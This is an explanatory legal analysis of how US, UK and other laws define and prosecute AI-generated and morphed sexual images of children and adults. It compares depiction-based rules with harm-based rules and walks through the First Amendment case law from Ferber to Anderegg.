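# Defining prohibited AI-generated sexual images by what they depict or by whom they harm

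## Two ways to define a prohibited image

A synthetic image is one that software, including generative AI, has wholly or partly produced or altered. Synthetic sexual images have multiplied. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse images online, showing that AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse rose about 265-fold between 2024 and 2025. It also cites an estimate that websites for making fake nudes of real people draw more than 40 million visitors a month. Legislators in many countries have responded by extending old laws or writing new ones. They have defined the images they prohibit in two ways, by what the images depict or by whom they harm.

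A depiction-based rule prohibits an image because of what it shows, whether or not a real person is in it. A harm-based rule prohibits an image because making, keeping or sharing it injured a real person or is likely to. A quick test is whether the rule would still apply if the person in the image had never existed. If it would, the rule is depiction-based.

The law of England and Wales defines some prohibited sexual images by what they depict and others by whom they harm. Its law on "prohibited images" of children covers cartoons and drawings, even if no real child is involved. Its law on sharing intimate images of adults without consent requires a real person who could have consented. Mai and colleagues find the same split more widely. A non-consensual intimate image, meaning a nude or sexual image of an adult made or shared without that adult's consent, must depict a real person whom a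 viewer could identify from the image or from what accompanies it. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which older statutes call "child pornography") does not always require a real child.

### The reason for a rule and its test

Every law prohibiting AI-generated sexual images has a reason, which is what legislators hope to achieve, and a test, which is what a prosecutor has to prove. The two are easy to confuse because a law can exist solely to prevent harm without requiring the prosecutor to prove that any harm occurred.

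The US Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 banned sexual images that "appear to be" of a minor. Congress wanted to protect real children. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002)* recounts that members argued paedophiles would feed their appetites on such images, use them to coax children into sexual activity, and benefit when prosecutors could no longer tell real abuse from fake. But the Act defined the images by what they depicted, so a prosecutor did not have to show that an image had harmed a child.

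The reason for a prohibition can also limit the test for what it covers. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed states to ban the distribution of sexual images of real children because making them injures the child. It held that "the nature of the harm" confined the offence to works that visually depict sexual conduct by children below a stated age. The prosecutor need not show that the particular child suffered. The rule still counts as harm-based, even though most of its wording concerns content, because it does not cover images of children who do not exist.

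Rules about images of adults usually depend on consent and do not require proof of harm. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of another person without either their consent or a reasonable belief that they consented, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the image caused distress.

Separating the reason for a ban from the test for what it prohibits also makes clear which of the two an objection challenges. Someone who doubts that drawings lead to abuse is challenging the reason for banning them. A person who fully accepts that reason might still object that the test would prohibit a museum catalogue.

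### The four parts of a ban

Both kinds of ban specify the content shown, the person protected, the conduct prohibited and the accused's state of mind.

Content includes both what a picture shows and how real it looks. In England and Wales, one statute covers indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs" of children, a term that includes photorealistic AI output. A separate statute covers drawings and animations and sets a different threshold for what they must show. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) classifies abuse images as authentic, realistic, photorealistic or artistic, and notes that legal frameworks typically do not distinguish realistic images from photorealistic ones.

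A law may protect an identifiable adult, an actual child, or anyone who looks like a child. Laws that protect people based on how old they look predate image generators. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ferber* that Indiana defined a child, for this purpose, as someone who "is or appears to be" under 16.

Mai and colleagues distinguish five acts that criminal law may address: creating an image, possessing it, distributing it, supplying a tool or service that produces it, and supplying materials that teach others how to make it. The law in England and Wales punishes all five when the images depict children. The tools include nudification software, which turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual one. Laws on fake sexual images of adults vary widely between countries. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly,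 reports that South Korea punishes creating such images with up to seven years in prison, and possessing, buying, saving or watching them with up to three. The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act covers publishing such images and threatening to publish them, but not making them privately.

The state of mind an offence requires, meaning what the accused must have known, intended or ignored, often decides the case. In the Republic of Ireland, a person who shares an intimate image without consent commits the offence that Bailie describes only if he intends to cause harm or is reckless about causing it. In the Netherlands, a person who distributes an image can meet the requirement if he reasonably should have known that someone made it deliberately and without consent. Florida punishes possession of an altered sexual image of an identifiable person only if the possessor intends to promote it maliciously.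 In *Ferber*, the US Supreme Court set a constitutional minimum for all such offences in the United States by requiring some element of guilty knowledge before a state may convict.

A ban can therefore take harm into account in more than one way. Irish law does so through the accused's state of mind about causing harm, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act does so partly by requiring that the victim be identifiable.

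### When the harm occurs

An image can injure people when someone produces it, when it circulates, and later through its effects on viewers or third parties.

Producing a camera image of child abuse is itself abuse. A synthetic image may be made without abusing a child, although its maker may have started from a real child's photograph, or the model may have been trained on abuse images. Circulating an image causes further harm. The *Ferber* Court called images of real children "a permanent record" of the child's participation and reasoned that their spread makes the harm worse. Circulating a fake nude of an adult does similar harm, because the humiliation grows as more people see it. A threat to share an image can do damage before anyone else has seen it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites a finding that, among reports of financial sexual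 extortion of children where the tactics were identifiable, 11% involved fabricated sexual images of the child.

The effects on viewers and third parties are more varied and harder to establish. Ó Ciardha and colleagues list seven kinds of harm from AI-generated CSAM. Two have obvious victims: real children whom the images depict, and adolescents whose classmates make explicit images of them. Offenders can also use the images to groom or blackmail a child. Police may lose time working out whether the child in a picture is real and needs rescue, and a paying market encourages further production. Finally, viewers may become desensitised or move on to other offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues are more tentative about these last two harms, writing that such material "may serve as" a bridge into offending. They drew their evidence largely from industry and charity reports, news stories and earlier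 arguments, so the list is a better guide to the range of harms than to how often each occurs.

If the person in an image does not exist, making or sharing the image cannot harm them. The case for banning it must then rest on harm to other people, or on something besides harm, such as a community's sense of decency. Arguments over rules based on what an image depicts therefore tend to become arguments about what viewers go on to do.

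Legislators also disagree about how early the law should apply. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) puts child sexual abuse images in their own category because society regards generating them as harmful in itself. It describes them as the only generated likenesses that some jurisdictions punish people for storing or viewing in private, but South Korea now also punishes people for possessing or watching fake sexual images of adults.

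### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits American legislators' choice between the two kinds of rule. It forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, and in this field pictures count as speech. Courts presume that a law is unconstitutional if it is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic or message. To overcome that presumption, the government must pass strict scrutiny by proving that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) calls this "a very difficult standard for the government to satisfy".

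Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a legislature that bans a type of sexual image cannot avoid strict scrutiny by pointing to the children or adults it hopes to protect. The case concerned an Arizona town that allowed "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet but limited signs directing people to church services and similar events to six square feet. A lower court upheld the rules because the town did not object to anyone's message. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges must first look at whether a law singles out speech by its content on its face, and that a benign motive does not save a law that does. The legislature's reasons for the ban matter afterwards, when the court considers whether it serves a compelling interest.

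Legislators may generally regulate speech because of its content if it falls into one of a few unprotected categories. The Congressional Research Service lists obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement, fighting words, true threats, speech integral to criminal conduct, and child pornography. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to add categories, and has refused to add violent entertainment or depictions of animal cruelty. The child pornography category covers images of actual children. Obscenity matters most for sexual images in which no real person appears.

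The test for obscenity comes from *Miller v. California* (1973), in which the U.S. Supreme Court set three conditions, all of which a work must meet:

- an average person, judging by the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (shameful or morbid) interest in sex;
- it shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct;
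- as a whole, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

This is a depiction-based rule, since none of the conditions concerns a real person. The *Ferber* Court said that whether a work appeals to prurient interest has no connection with whether a child was harmed in making it. The rule is also narrow. The *Miller* Court gave medical textbooks with graphic illustrations of anatomy as an example of work with serious value, and much pornography is not obscene either. The Court has stated that sexual expression which is "indecent but not obscene" has First Amendment protection, as reproduced in the University of Virginia's *Free Speech* collection. Because juries apply local standards, the same picture may be obscene in one state and lawful in another.

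Under the overbreadth doctrine, courts strike down a law that prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech it can lawfully ban. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the 1996 Act on this ground in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

Courts do not always apply strict scrutiny to laws restricting sexual material. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires certain sexual websites to check that visitors are 18 or older. According to SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, the majority applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test, because it held that the law burdens adults' speech only incidentally. The Harvard Law Review's *Constitutional Law Leading Case* predicts that the ruling will have little effect beyond sexual content, because no other content is protected for adults but not for minors.

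### Content specifications

Companies that build image generators face the same choice when they write a content specification, the rules on what a model may and may not generate. Developers apply these rules partly in training, by keeping some material out of the data and rewarding outputs that comply, and partly through instructions placed ahead of the user's request. They can also use filters, separate programs that check the request before the model acts on it or the finished image before the user receives it. Mai and colleagues point out that a company running its model as an online service can monitor use in this way, but one that releases the model for download cannot. The model has little to go on beyond a request and perhaps a photograph, and neither can establish whether the woman in the photograph agreed. A harm-based rule therefore has to rely on a proxy, something detectable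 that stands in for a fact that is not. Some depiction-based rules are easier to apply, but obscenity, as Mai and colleagues note, requires a judgement about context that cannot be made from the image alone.

### Seven test cases

The following cases separate the rules from one another:

1. a photorealistic nude of an adult who does not exist;
2. a nude that someone makes from a colleague's photograph and keeps private;
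3. the same nude, once its maker has posted it;
4. a photorealistic sexual image of a child who does not exist;
5. a drawing of the same;
6. a sexual image of a figure who looks under 18 but whose maker states that it is an adult;
7. an explicit satirical picture of a head of government.

The invented adult is the easiest case for a harm-based rule because there is nobody to protect. In the United States, the picture is legal to make unless it is obscene. Posting the colleague's nude does not change what it depicts, so a law that treats making it differently from posting it must do so through the conduct it bans. The photorealistic child and the drawn child differ only in realism. For the figure of disputed age, the picture conflicts with its maker's description, and legislators have to decide which counts. The head of government is real, identifiable and presumably unwilling, which is normally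 enough for a harm-based rule to apply. But the picture is also political speech, which the Congressional Research Service places at the core of First Amendment protection.

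## Sexual images of children who do not exist in US law

US federal prosecutors can charge people over sexual images of children who do not exist, but generally only if the images are obscene. Otherwise the First Amendment protects the images. The Supreme Court reached this position by first identifying what made pictures of real children different from other pornography, then declining to apply that reasoning to pictures with no real child in them.

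### Five reasons that depend on a real child

Paul Ferber sold an undercover police officer two sexual films of young boys. New York law banned distributing such films of children under 16 whether or not they were obscene. The state's highest court threw out his conviction, partly because the law might also cover medical and educational books. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the Supreme Court reversed, and held that sexual images of real children need not meet the *Miller* test for obscenity before a state can ban them. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the text of a recent appeal ruling that goes back over all the main cases, lists the Court's five reasons:

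1. Protecting children from sexual exploitation is a government objective of "surpassing importance".
2. Distributing the images is bound up with the abuse they record, and makes its harm worse.
3. Advertising and selling the images gives people a financial motive to produce them.
4. The value of such photographs and performances is "exceedingly modest, if not de minimis".
5. Putting the whole category outside the First Amendment fitted the Court's earlier decisions about speech.

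The first three reasons assume that a child took part. If no child did, there is no abuse to record or to pay for.

The fourth reason concerns the value of a picture. The *Ferber* Court thought artists would lose little from the ban because fiction stayed legal. A director who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger, or simulate it some other way. Because the reason depends on that alternative, it does not readily extend to drawings. The fifth reason adds little because it depends on how the Court had weighed the other four.

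### Possession at home

*Ferber* concerned a seller. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) was an obstacle to extending it to people who merely keep such images. In *Stanley*, police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's home, and Georgia had convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court accepted that Georgia had broad power to regulate obscenity, but held that this power did not extend to private possession at home. It reasoned that people have a right to receive information and ideas "regardless of their social worth", and a right to privacy at home. The Court also rejected Georgia's claim that it had a right to protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity.

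Later decisions kept this exception narrow. The Court held that the right to possess obscene films at home does not include a right to buy them, import them for private use or carry them across state lines.

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) police found four sexual photographs of adolescents in the defendant's home, and he argued that *Stanley* protected him. The Court disagreed, reasoning that Ohio was trying to protect the children in such photographs by destroying the market for them, not to regulate his mind. It held that the state could reasonably expect punishing viewers to reduce demand and therefore production. The Court added that the photographs permanently record the abuse, and that paedophiles appeared to use such material to draw other children into sexual activity.

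The point about grooming differs from the other two because it concerns what somebody can do with a picture, and a convincing fake might serve a groomer as well as a real photograph. If the Court had treated this point as sufficient by itself, states could have banned images of invented children on the same ground. The federal government soon argued that such images could be banned for this reason.

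### Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition

Until 1996, federal law defined child pornography as images made using actual minors. That year, the Child Pornography Prevention Act extended the ban on producing, distributing and possessing it to any sexually explicit image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated images made without a real child. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, brought a facial challenge, attacking the law as written without waiting for a particular prosecution.

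In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court began with the two grounds it had already recognised for banning sexual images. The government could not rely on one of them, obscenity, because prosecutors did not have to prove any of the *Miller* conditions under the Act. A picture could be illegal even if it had serious value and was not patently offensive. The Court mentioned *Romeo and Juliet* and the film *American Beauty* as examples of serious work about teenage sexuality that the Act put at risk.

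The other ground was *Ferber*, which the Court read as aimed at the "production of the work, not its content". Virtual CSAM shows no actual child, so it records no crime and its production creates no victim. *Osborne* did not help the government either, because the Court had based that decision on concern for the children in the photographs. The *Ferber* Court had also relied on simulated scenes as a lawful alternative, and the Act made those scenes a crime.

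So the government needed a new justification. It offered four.

The government argued first that paedophiles could use virtual images to groom children. The Court replied that they could use cartoons, video games and candy too. Legislators may punish an adult who gives a child unsuitable material, but they cannot keep material from all adults because some of it might reach a child. A ban meant to prevent grooming was "not narrowly drawn".

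The government also argued that virtual images encourage paedophiles to offend. The Court replied that a mere tendency to encourage crime does not justify a ban on speech. It found that the government had shown only a "remote connection" between the images and any resulting abuse, and that a ban would require a significantly stronger and more direct one.

The government's third argument was that real and virtual images circulate in the same market, so eliminating the real ones meant banning both. The Court found this implausible. If buyers could not tell the two apart, it reasoned, virtual images should drive out real ones, because few pornographers would risk prison for abusing a child when a fictional picture would sell just as well.

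That reply assumes that people abuse children in order to sell pictures. A Senate committee took a different view the following year, describing the images as "a byproduct of, and not the primary reason for, the sexual abuse of children". *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026), written on behalf of a man convicted over cartoons, quotes the committee's report at length. If the committee was right, cheap fakes will not stop many abusers. But its finding also weakens the government's case, because a ban on fakes would not remove the abusers' main motive either.

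Finally, the government argued that it was difficult to prove that a realistic picture depicted a real child. The Court answered that the government "may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech", and that a legal image does not become illegal merely because it resembles an illegal one.

Two of these replies depended on facts, and better research could show that virtual images do lead to abuse or that they sustain the trade in images of real children. The replies about grooming and proof rested on principle, and it is less clear what evidence would have changed the majority's mind.

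The Court struck down the "appears to be" wording and a companion ban on material that "conveys the impression" of showing a minor. It did not rule on the Act's ban on morphed images, which are made by altering innocent pictures of real children, because nobody had challenged it.

### What Justices Thomas and O'Connor expected

Justice Thomas agreed with the result but left open whether problems of proof could later justify regulation. At the time, the government could say only that defendants were claiming their images were computer-generated, not that juries were acquitting them on that basis. He wrote that technology might advance until it became "impossible to enforce actual child pornography laws". The government might then have a compelling interest in regulating "some narrow category" of lawful speech to enforce those laws.

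Justice O'Connor thought that day was close and would have upheld part of the Act. She agreed that Congress could not ban pornography with adult actors who looked young. For computer-generated images, she would have read "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from" and allowed a ban on that basis.

Under Thomas's suggestion, the law would depend on the state of technology. The same image could be lawful in 2002 and unlawful later, once fakes were good enough. This is an unusual way to treat speech, though courts commonly ask whether the government has a less restrictive way to achieve its aim, and the answer can change over time.

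### Congress tries again

In 2003 Congress passed the PROTECT Act, which replaced the wording the Supreme Court had struck down and created a new offence. Hall and Carpenter quote the Senate committee as saying it wrote the bill "to work within the limitations established by that decision".

The definition of child pornography in section 2256(8)(B) of the federal criminal code now includes a computer image that is "indistinguishable from" one of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. This wording replaced "appears to be". The test is whether an ordinary person would conclude that the minor was real. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings do not count.

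On its face, this rule is depiction-based and resembles the one the Court had just struck down, but it differs in the defence it allows. A prosecutor can make the initial case by showing that the child looks real, but the accused escapes conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. The offence therefore still concerns real children, but Congress had moved the burden of proof on that point from the prosecutor to the accused.

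Making a criminal defendant prove that his speech is lawful is a serious step, and the majority in *Free Speech Coalition* had already warned that it raised constitutional difficulties. In 2003 the rule was at least easier to defend, because an image that looked real almost certainly was real. The committee found that the "overwhelming majority" of such images showed actual children, and that realistic synthetic ones would remain prohibitively expensive for the foreseeable future. Hall and Carpenter point out that realistic fakes are now cheap and available to almost anyone online, so appearance is much weaker evidence than it was when Congress wrote the rule.

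The PROTECT Act also made it a crime to offer or request material presented as showing real child abuse. The Supreme Court upheld that offence in *United States v. Williams* (2008). Someone who advertises a synthetic image as real can therefore be guilty even if the image itself is lawful.

### Section 1466A and the second limb

The new offence, section 1466A, applies to a visual depiction "of any kind", expressly including drawings and cartoons, that is obscene and shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the minor exists. One part of the section covers producing, distributing, receiving and possessing with intent to distribute, and another covers simple possession.

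This rule is based on what an image depicts, and it allows no defence based on how the image was made. Hall and Carpenter call it a "workaround" for *Free Speech Coalition* and object that it imposes the same liability whether the child is imaginary or real. "Workaround" is a fair description, although Congress was using a power that the Court had left it. The majority in 2002 had objected that the earlier Act made no attempt to follow *Miller*.

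Section 1466A also has a second provision, which covers images that show, or appear to show, a minor in sexual intercourse or in certain violent or otherwise extreme acts. Under this provision, a prosecutor has to prove only one of the three *Miller* conditions, that the image lacks serious value. The provision repeats the "appears to be" wording that the Supreme Court struck down in 2002.

In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a federal trial court in Iowa held the second limb overbroad. The defendant, Christopher Handley, a collector of Japanese comics, later pleaded guilty under the obscenity limb and received six months in prison. The ruling does not bind other courts. In *United States v. Dean* (2011), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, upheld the second limb because it did not think the limb covered enough protected speech to be overbroad.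 The second limb remains in the statute, but its validity is in doubt.

### Cartoons in the appeals courts

Courts have been much more willing to uphold the part of the law that covers obscene images. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit upheld convictions for using a computer to receive obscene Japanese cartoons of children. *Stanley* did not protect Whorley because he was charged with receiving the cartoons through interstate commerce, not merely with having them. In *United States v. Buie* (2019), the Eighth Circuit rejected a facial challenge to the ban on simple possession, reasoning that the ban covered only obscene images.

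The Eighth Circuit went further in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), a case about three anime pictures of young boys in sexual acts with a woman. Officers searching Seaton's computer found the pictures and deleted images of real child abuse. A jury convicted Seaton, a former Little Rock police officer, of receiving the obscene cartoons and possessing the real images. He received 84 months in prison for the two offences together.

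Seaton argued that he could not be guilty over the cartoons because they depicted no real child. The Eighth Circuit held that obscene images have no First Amendment protection "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children". *Free Speech Coalition* did not apply because the law at issue there had not required obscenity. The court then decided that a reasonable jury could find these pictures obscene. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent.

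Seaton petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026. His lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, made three arguments about the cartoons.

Hall and Carpenter argue from the statute's wording that federal law defines a minor as a "person" under 18, a person is a human being, and a cartoon character is not one. This conflicts with the provision that the minor need not exist. They reply that Congress only meant to spare prosecutors from having to prove a child's name and date of birth. But the provision's wording is broader than that, and it is difficult to see why Congress would have listed drawings and cartoons if it had meant to cover only real children.

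They next argued that a cartoon character has no age, so any age a viewer assigns is a guess. Some characters are aliens or have superhuman powers, and an adult character may look young. This makes borderline figures hard to classify, but the argument is weak where everything in the picture indicates a child.

The third argument is stronger. Most jurors will find any sexual picture of a child offensive, so the obscenity requirement may exclude very little in practice. If so, a prosecutor can use section 1466A to prosecute nearly everything that the Court protected in 2002. A jury must still consider the work as a whole and may not use local standards to decide whether it has serious value, and judges can overrule the jury, as the Supreme Court did in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974). These safeguards protect a novelist or film-maker more than somebody with three stand-alone pictures on a hard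 drive.

On 27 March 2026 the Solicitor General waived the government's right to respond to the petition unless the Court asked it to (Sauer, 2026, *Waiver*). The Court does not normally take a case without first asking for a response, so the waiver suggests that the government thought the Court was unlikely to take this one.

### United States v. Anderegg

These cases left open whether a person may keep an obscene image of an invented child at home. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, decided that question on 25 August 2026 in *United States v. Anderegg*.

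According to the government, the case began in October 2023, when Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor's account sexual images of children that appeared to be AI-generated. Investigators linked the user's account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and laptop. They allege that he used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that runs on a personal computer, to produce hundreds of photorealistic images. The government conceded that the charged images did not depict an actual child and that it could not link them to one.

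Prosecutors charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images. They also charged him with transferring obscene material to a minor. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge because of *Stanley* and let the others stand. The government appealed the dismissal and lost.

The government tried to distinguish *Stanley* in two ways. It first argued that Anderegg's possession involved interstate commerce, because his computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges were not persuaded, according to the ruling on Law.co. The films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines as well, and the commerce requirement exists mainly to give Congress power to legislate. The decisions that narrowed *Stanley* had all involved importing, transporting or distributing obscene material to some degree, but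 the government admitted that on this charge it would rely solely on possession in the home.

The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material involving adults, citing a sentence from *Williams*. The judges thought that sentence merely described the usual distinction between obscenity and CSAM. The *Stanley* Court had focused on where the films were rather than what they showed.

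The judges still had to consider *Osborne*. If virtual CSAM resembled real CSAM more closely than it resembled ordinary obscenity, the government could ban it at home too, and the *Stanley* Court had said that compelling reasons might sometimes override the right. The government cited grooming, the normalising of abuse, the market for real images and the difficulty of proof, but the Supreme Court had rejected all of these reasons in 2002. It had left room for stronger evidence that virtual images lead to abuse, but the judges found that the government had merely restated its old arguments. They also looked at the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

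This part of the ruling is open to dispute. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court considered images that were not obscene and asked whether the government's reasons justified banning protected speech. Anderegg's images were allegedly obscene, so he had no right to sell them or send them to anyone. One could argue that the same reasons should count for more against such material, even if they were too weak to justify the 1996 Act. The judges in effect answered that *Stanley* gives home possession its own constitutional protection, and that reasons the Supreme Court had found inadequate could not overcome it. An appeals court could hardly rule otherwise without second-guessing the Supreme Court, and the judges admitted to "some misgivings" about the result.

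Judge Lee, who wrote the ruling, set out some of those misgivings in a separate opinion that Judge Kolar joined. He quoted the warnings of Thomas and O'Connor and noted expert evidence that what they foresaw may now be happening. Reports of AI-generated images now take up investigators' time, and offenders may disguise pictures of real abuse to look synthetic. He also raised the possibility, which the government had not argued, that demand for AI-generated images might increase demand for real ones to train models on. The record did not contain enough evidence to decide any of this, so he asked the Supreme Court for guidance "if an appropriate case should arise".

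*Anderegg* could be that case, although the government does not appear to have asked the Supreme Court to review it. The usual 90-day deadline was 23 November 2026, but an extension or a request for rehearing would make it later. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* (Calvert, 2026) argued in November that the ruling showed why the Court needed to clarify the law.

In the meantime, the right Anderegg won may be of little practical use to him or anyone else. A person who has such an image at home has usually either downloaded or generated it. Section 1466A punishes downloading as receipt and generating as production, and Anderegg still faces the production charge. The appeal did not concern whether *Stanley* might also protect someone who makes an obscene image at home and shows it to no one. That question will be hard to avoid, because making a picture with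 an image generator is nearly the same act as looking at it.

### What the government may punish

The table shows where these decisions leave federal law. "Yes" means that the government may punish the conduct.

| Conduct | Image of an actual child | Obscene image, no actual child | Other sexual image, no actual child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making it | Yes | Yes, though *Anderegg* leaves private making at home undecided | No |
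| Distributing it | Yes (*Ferber*) | Yes | No, unless someone offers it as real (*Williams*) |
| Receiving it | Yes | Yes (*Whorley*, *Seaton*) | No |
| Keeping it at home | Yes (*Osborne*) | No in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*), unsettled elsewhere | No |

*Buie* does not settle whether the possession offence can apply to images kept at home in the Eighth Circuit. The court refused to strike down the offence as a whole, but a defendant could still argue that it cannot apply to him in his own home. The last column also needs a caveat, because a court that followed *Dean* could use the second limb of section 1466A to convict a defendant over some images without proof that the images were fully obscene.

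If test cases 4 (a photorealistic image of an invented child) and 5 (a drawing of one) are both obscene, making or sending either is a federal crime, but a person in Wisconsin may keep either at home. If neither is obscene, the First Amendment protects both.

Realism mainly affects what each side must prove. A prosecutor can charge the photorealistic image as ordinary child pornography under the "indistinguishable from" wording, without proving obscenity, and its owner must show that nobody used a real child to make it. The owner of the drawing never has to prove this, because Congress excluded drawings from that definition.

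## Altered images of real children and models trained on abuse images

Suppose a man copies a photograph of his neighbour's daughter and puts her face on an adult's body in a pornographic picture. Nobody abused a child to make this morphed image, so it lacks the feature that led the Supreme Court to allow bans on CSAM in *Ferber*. But the girl is real and people who know her would recognise her, so it also differs from the virtual CSAM that the Court protected in *Free Speech Coalition*. American courts have disagreed since at least 2008 about which difference matters more.

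### The federal definition

Congress banned morphed images in 1996, in what is now section 2256(8)(C) of the federal criminal code. The provision covers any picture "created, adapted, or modified" so that an "identifiable minor" appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Under the definition Judge Restani (2011) quotes in *US v. Hotaling*, the person must have been under 18 either when the picture was made or altered, or in an image used to make it. The person must also be recognisable as an actual person by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark.

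An adult can therefore count as an identifiable minor if somebody alters an old school photograph of her. The prosecutor does not have to prove the child's name. The accused also cannot use the defence that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image, which Congress attached to the "indistinguishable from" wording.

This rule is harm-based because it applies only if the child is real. The picture does not have to look realistic, so a crude collage can qualify if viewers recognise the face.

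In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court described morphing as a "lower tech" way of making virtual images. Wilder (2024), in *Virtual Vice*, objects that people also made pictures of apparently invented children by morphing photographs more thoroughly. He argues that the real difference is whether the picture shows an identifiable child. That is the more useful distinction today, because image generators learn from photographs of huge numbers of people, and a viewer could recognise hardly any of them in a given image.

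The Court also remarked that morphed images "implicate the interests of real children", which makes them more like the pictures in *Ferber* than other virtual images are. It did not decide whether this similarity was enough to deny them First Amendment protection.

### Harm to reputation and feelings

John Hotaling put the faces of six girls on the bodies of adults. He got the girls' pictures from a computer he was repairing for one of their families and from photographs taken by his daughters and their friends. He argued that he had harmed no one, because the images merely recorded his fantasies.

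The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld his conviction for possession. Restani reasoned that the question was whether an image affects an actual minor's interests. These girls risked damage to their reputations and were distressed to know what a trusted adult had done. There was no evidence that Hotaling had published the images, but he had labelled many with the girls' first names and formatted them as web pages. The court considered the images "primed for entry into the distribution chain".

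The following year, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, took up a case against Dean Boland, a lawyer and technology expert. Boland had altered stock photographs of two girls aged five and six and shown the results in court to argue that people accused of possessing CSAM might not have known that the children were real. The girls' parents sued him and won $150,000 for each child.

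In *Doe v. Boland*, Judge Sutton (2012) compared the injury to defamation because a morphed image damages a child's reputation and emotional well-being much as a false statement would. He thought the injury differed from that of real CSAM only in degree. Boland argued that a child is harmed only if she learns of the picture while she is still a minor. Sutton answered that one could say the same of a collector who keeps real abuse images to himself.

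The comparison with defamation explains why Boland's motive was no defense. It fits less well when nobody else has seen the picture, because a false statement must reach a third person to count as defamation. Boland had shown his pictures to lawyers and court staff, so the Sixth Circuit did not need to decide whether making an image in complete privacy would have been enough for liability.

Sutton also argued that banning morphed images restricts artists very little. A director filming *Romeo and Juliet* may need an adult who looks young, but never needs the recognisable face of a real child who took no part in the film.

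### Participation in abuse

Other courts have asked whether a child took part in abuse. Marshall Zidel, a photographer at a summer camp in New Hampshire, put campers' faces on adults' bodies. The camp director found the images on a disc Zidel had given him, and the state convicted Zidel of possession.

The New Hampshire Supreme Court reversed. Justice Duggan (2008), in *State v. Zidel*, reasoned that *Osborne* allowed states to ban possession to protect children abused to make the pictures. No one had abused the campers to make Zidel's images, and images they did not know about could not distress them. Any harm would depend on Zidel later distributing the images, which the state had not charged him with doing.

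The California Court of Appeal (2011) reached the same result in *People v. Gerber*, in which a father had put his 13-year-old daughter's face on pornographic pictures of women. The court first read the state's possession law as covering only pictures in which a real child "personally" engaged in or simulated sexual conduct. It then held that the First Amendment protected possession of the altered pictures, because making them did not necessarily involve sexually exploiting a child.

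The case for this approach had grown stronger in 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Stevens* that a ban on depictions of animal cruelty was unconstitutional. The government had argued that such videos were as worthless as CSAM. The Court replied that *Ferber* was a "special case", because the market for CSAM was closely tied to the underlying abuse.

The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from Arkansas to North Dakota, relied on that explanation. Jeffrey Anderson had put the face of his 11-year-old half-sister on a picture of two adults having sex and sent it to her on Facebook. In *United States v. Anderson*, Judge Colloton (2014) held that the image did not automatically fall outside the First Amendment, since nobody had abused a minor to produce it. The court had treated a morphed image differently in 2005, but the body in that image belonged to a real boy whom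 someone had posed sexually.

Anderson still lost because the government satisfied strict scrutiny. The harm feared in *Free Speech Coalition* depended on what viewers might do later, whereas the picture harmed this girl directly. Colloton found that nothing less than a ban on sending it could have protected her.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected this reading of *Stevens* in *United States v. Mecham* (2020). Clifford Mecham had put his granddaughters' faces on pornographic pictures of adults, and a technician repairing his computer found the images. Judge Costa thought that one paragraph in a case about animal videos could not override the concern for children's reputations and feelings found throughout the Supreme Court's decisions on CSAM.

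Costa added that Mecham's argument would also undermine bans on real photographs. Federal law covers lascivious pictures of a child's genitals even if nobody touched the child. The Fifth Circuit had upheld the conviction of a man who filmed his stepdaughters with a hidden bathroom camera, although no sexual act took place. This is good evidence that a recorded assault was never the only ground for a ban. A defender of *Zidel* could reply that secret filming exploits a child while the picture is being made, and morphing does not.

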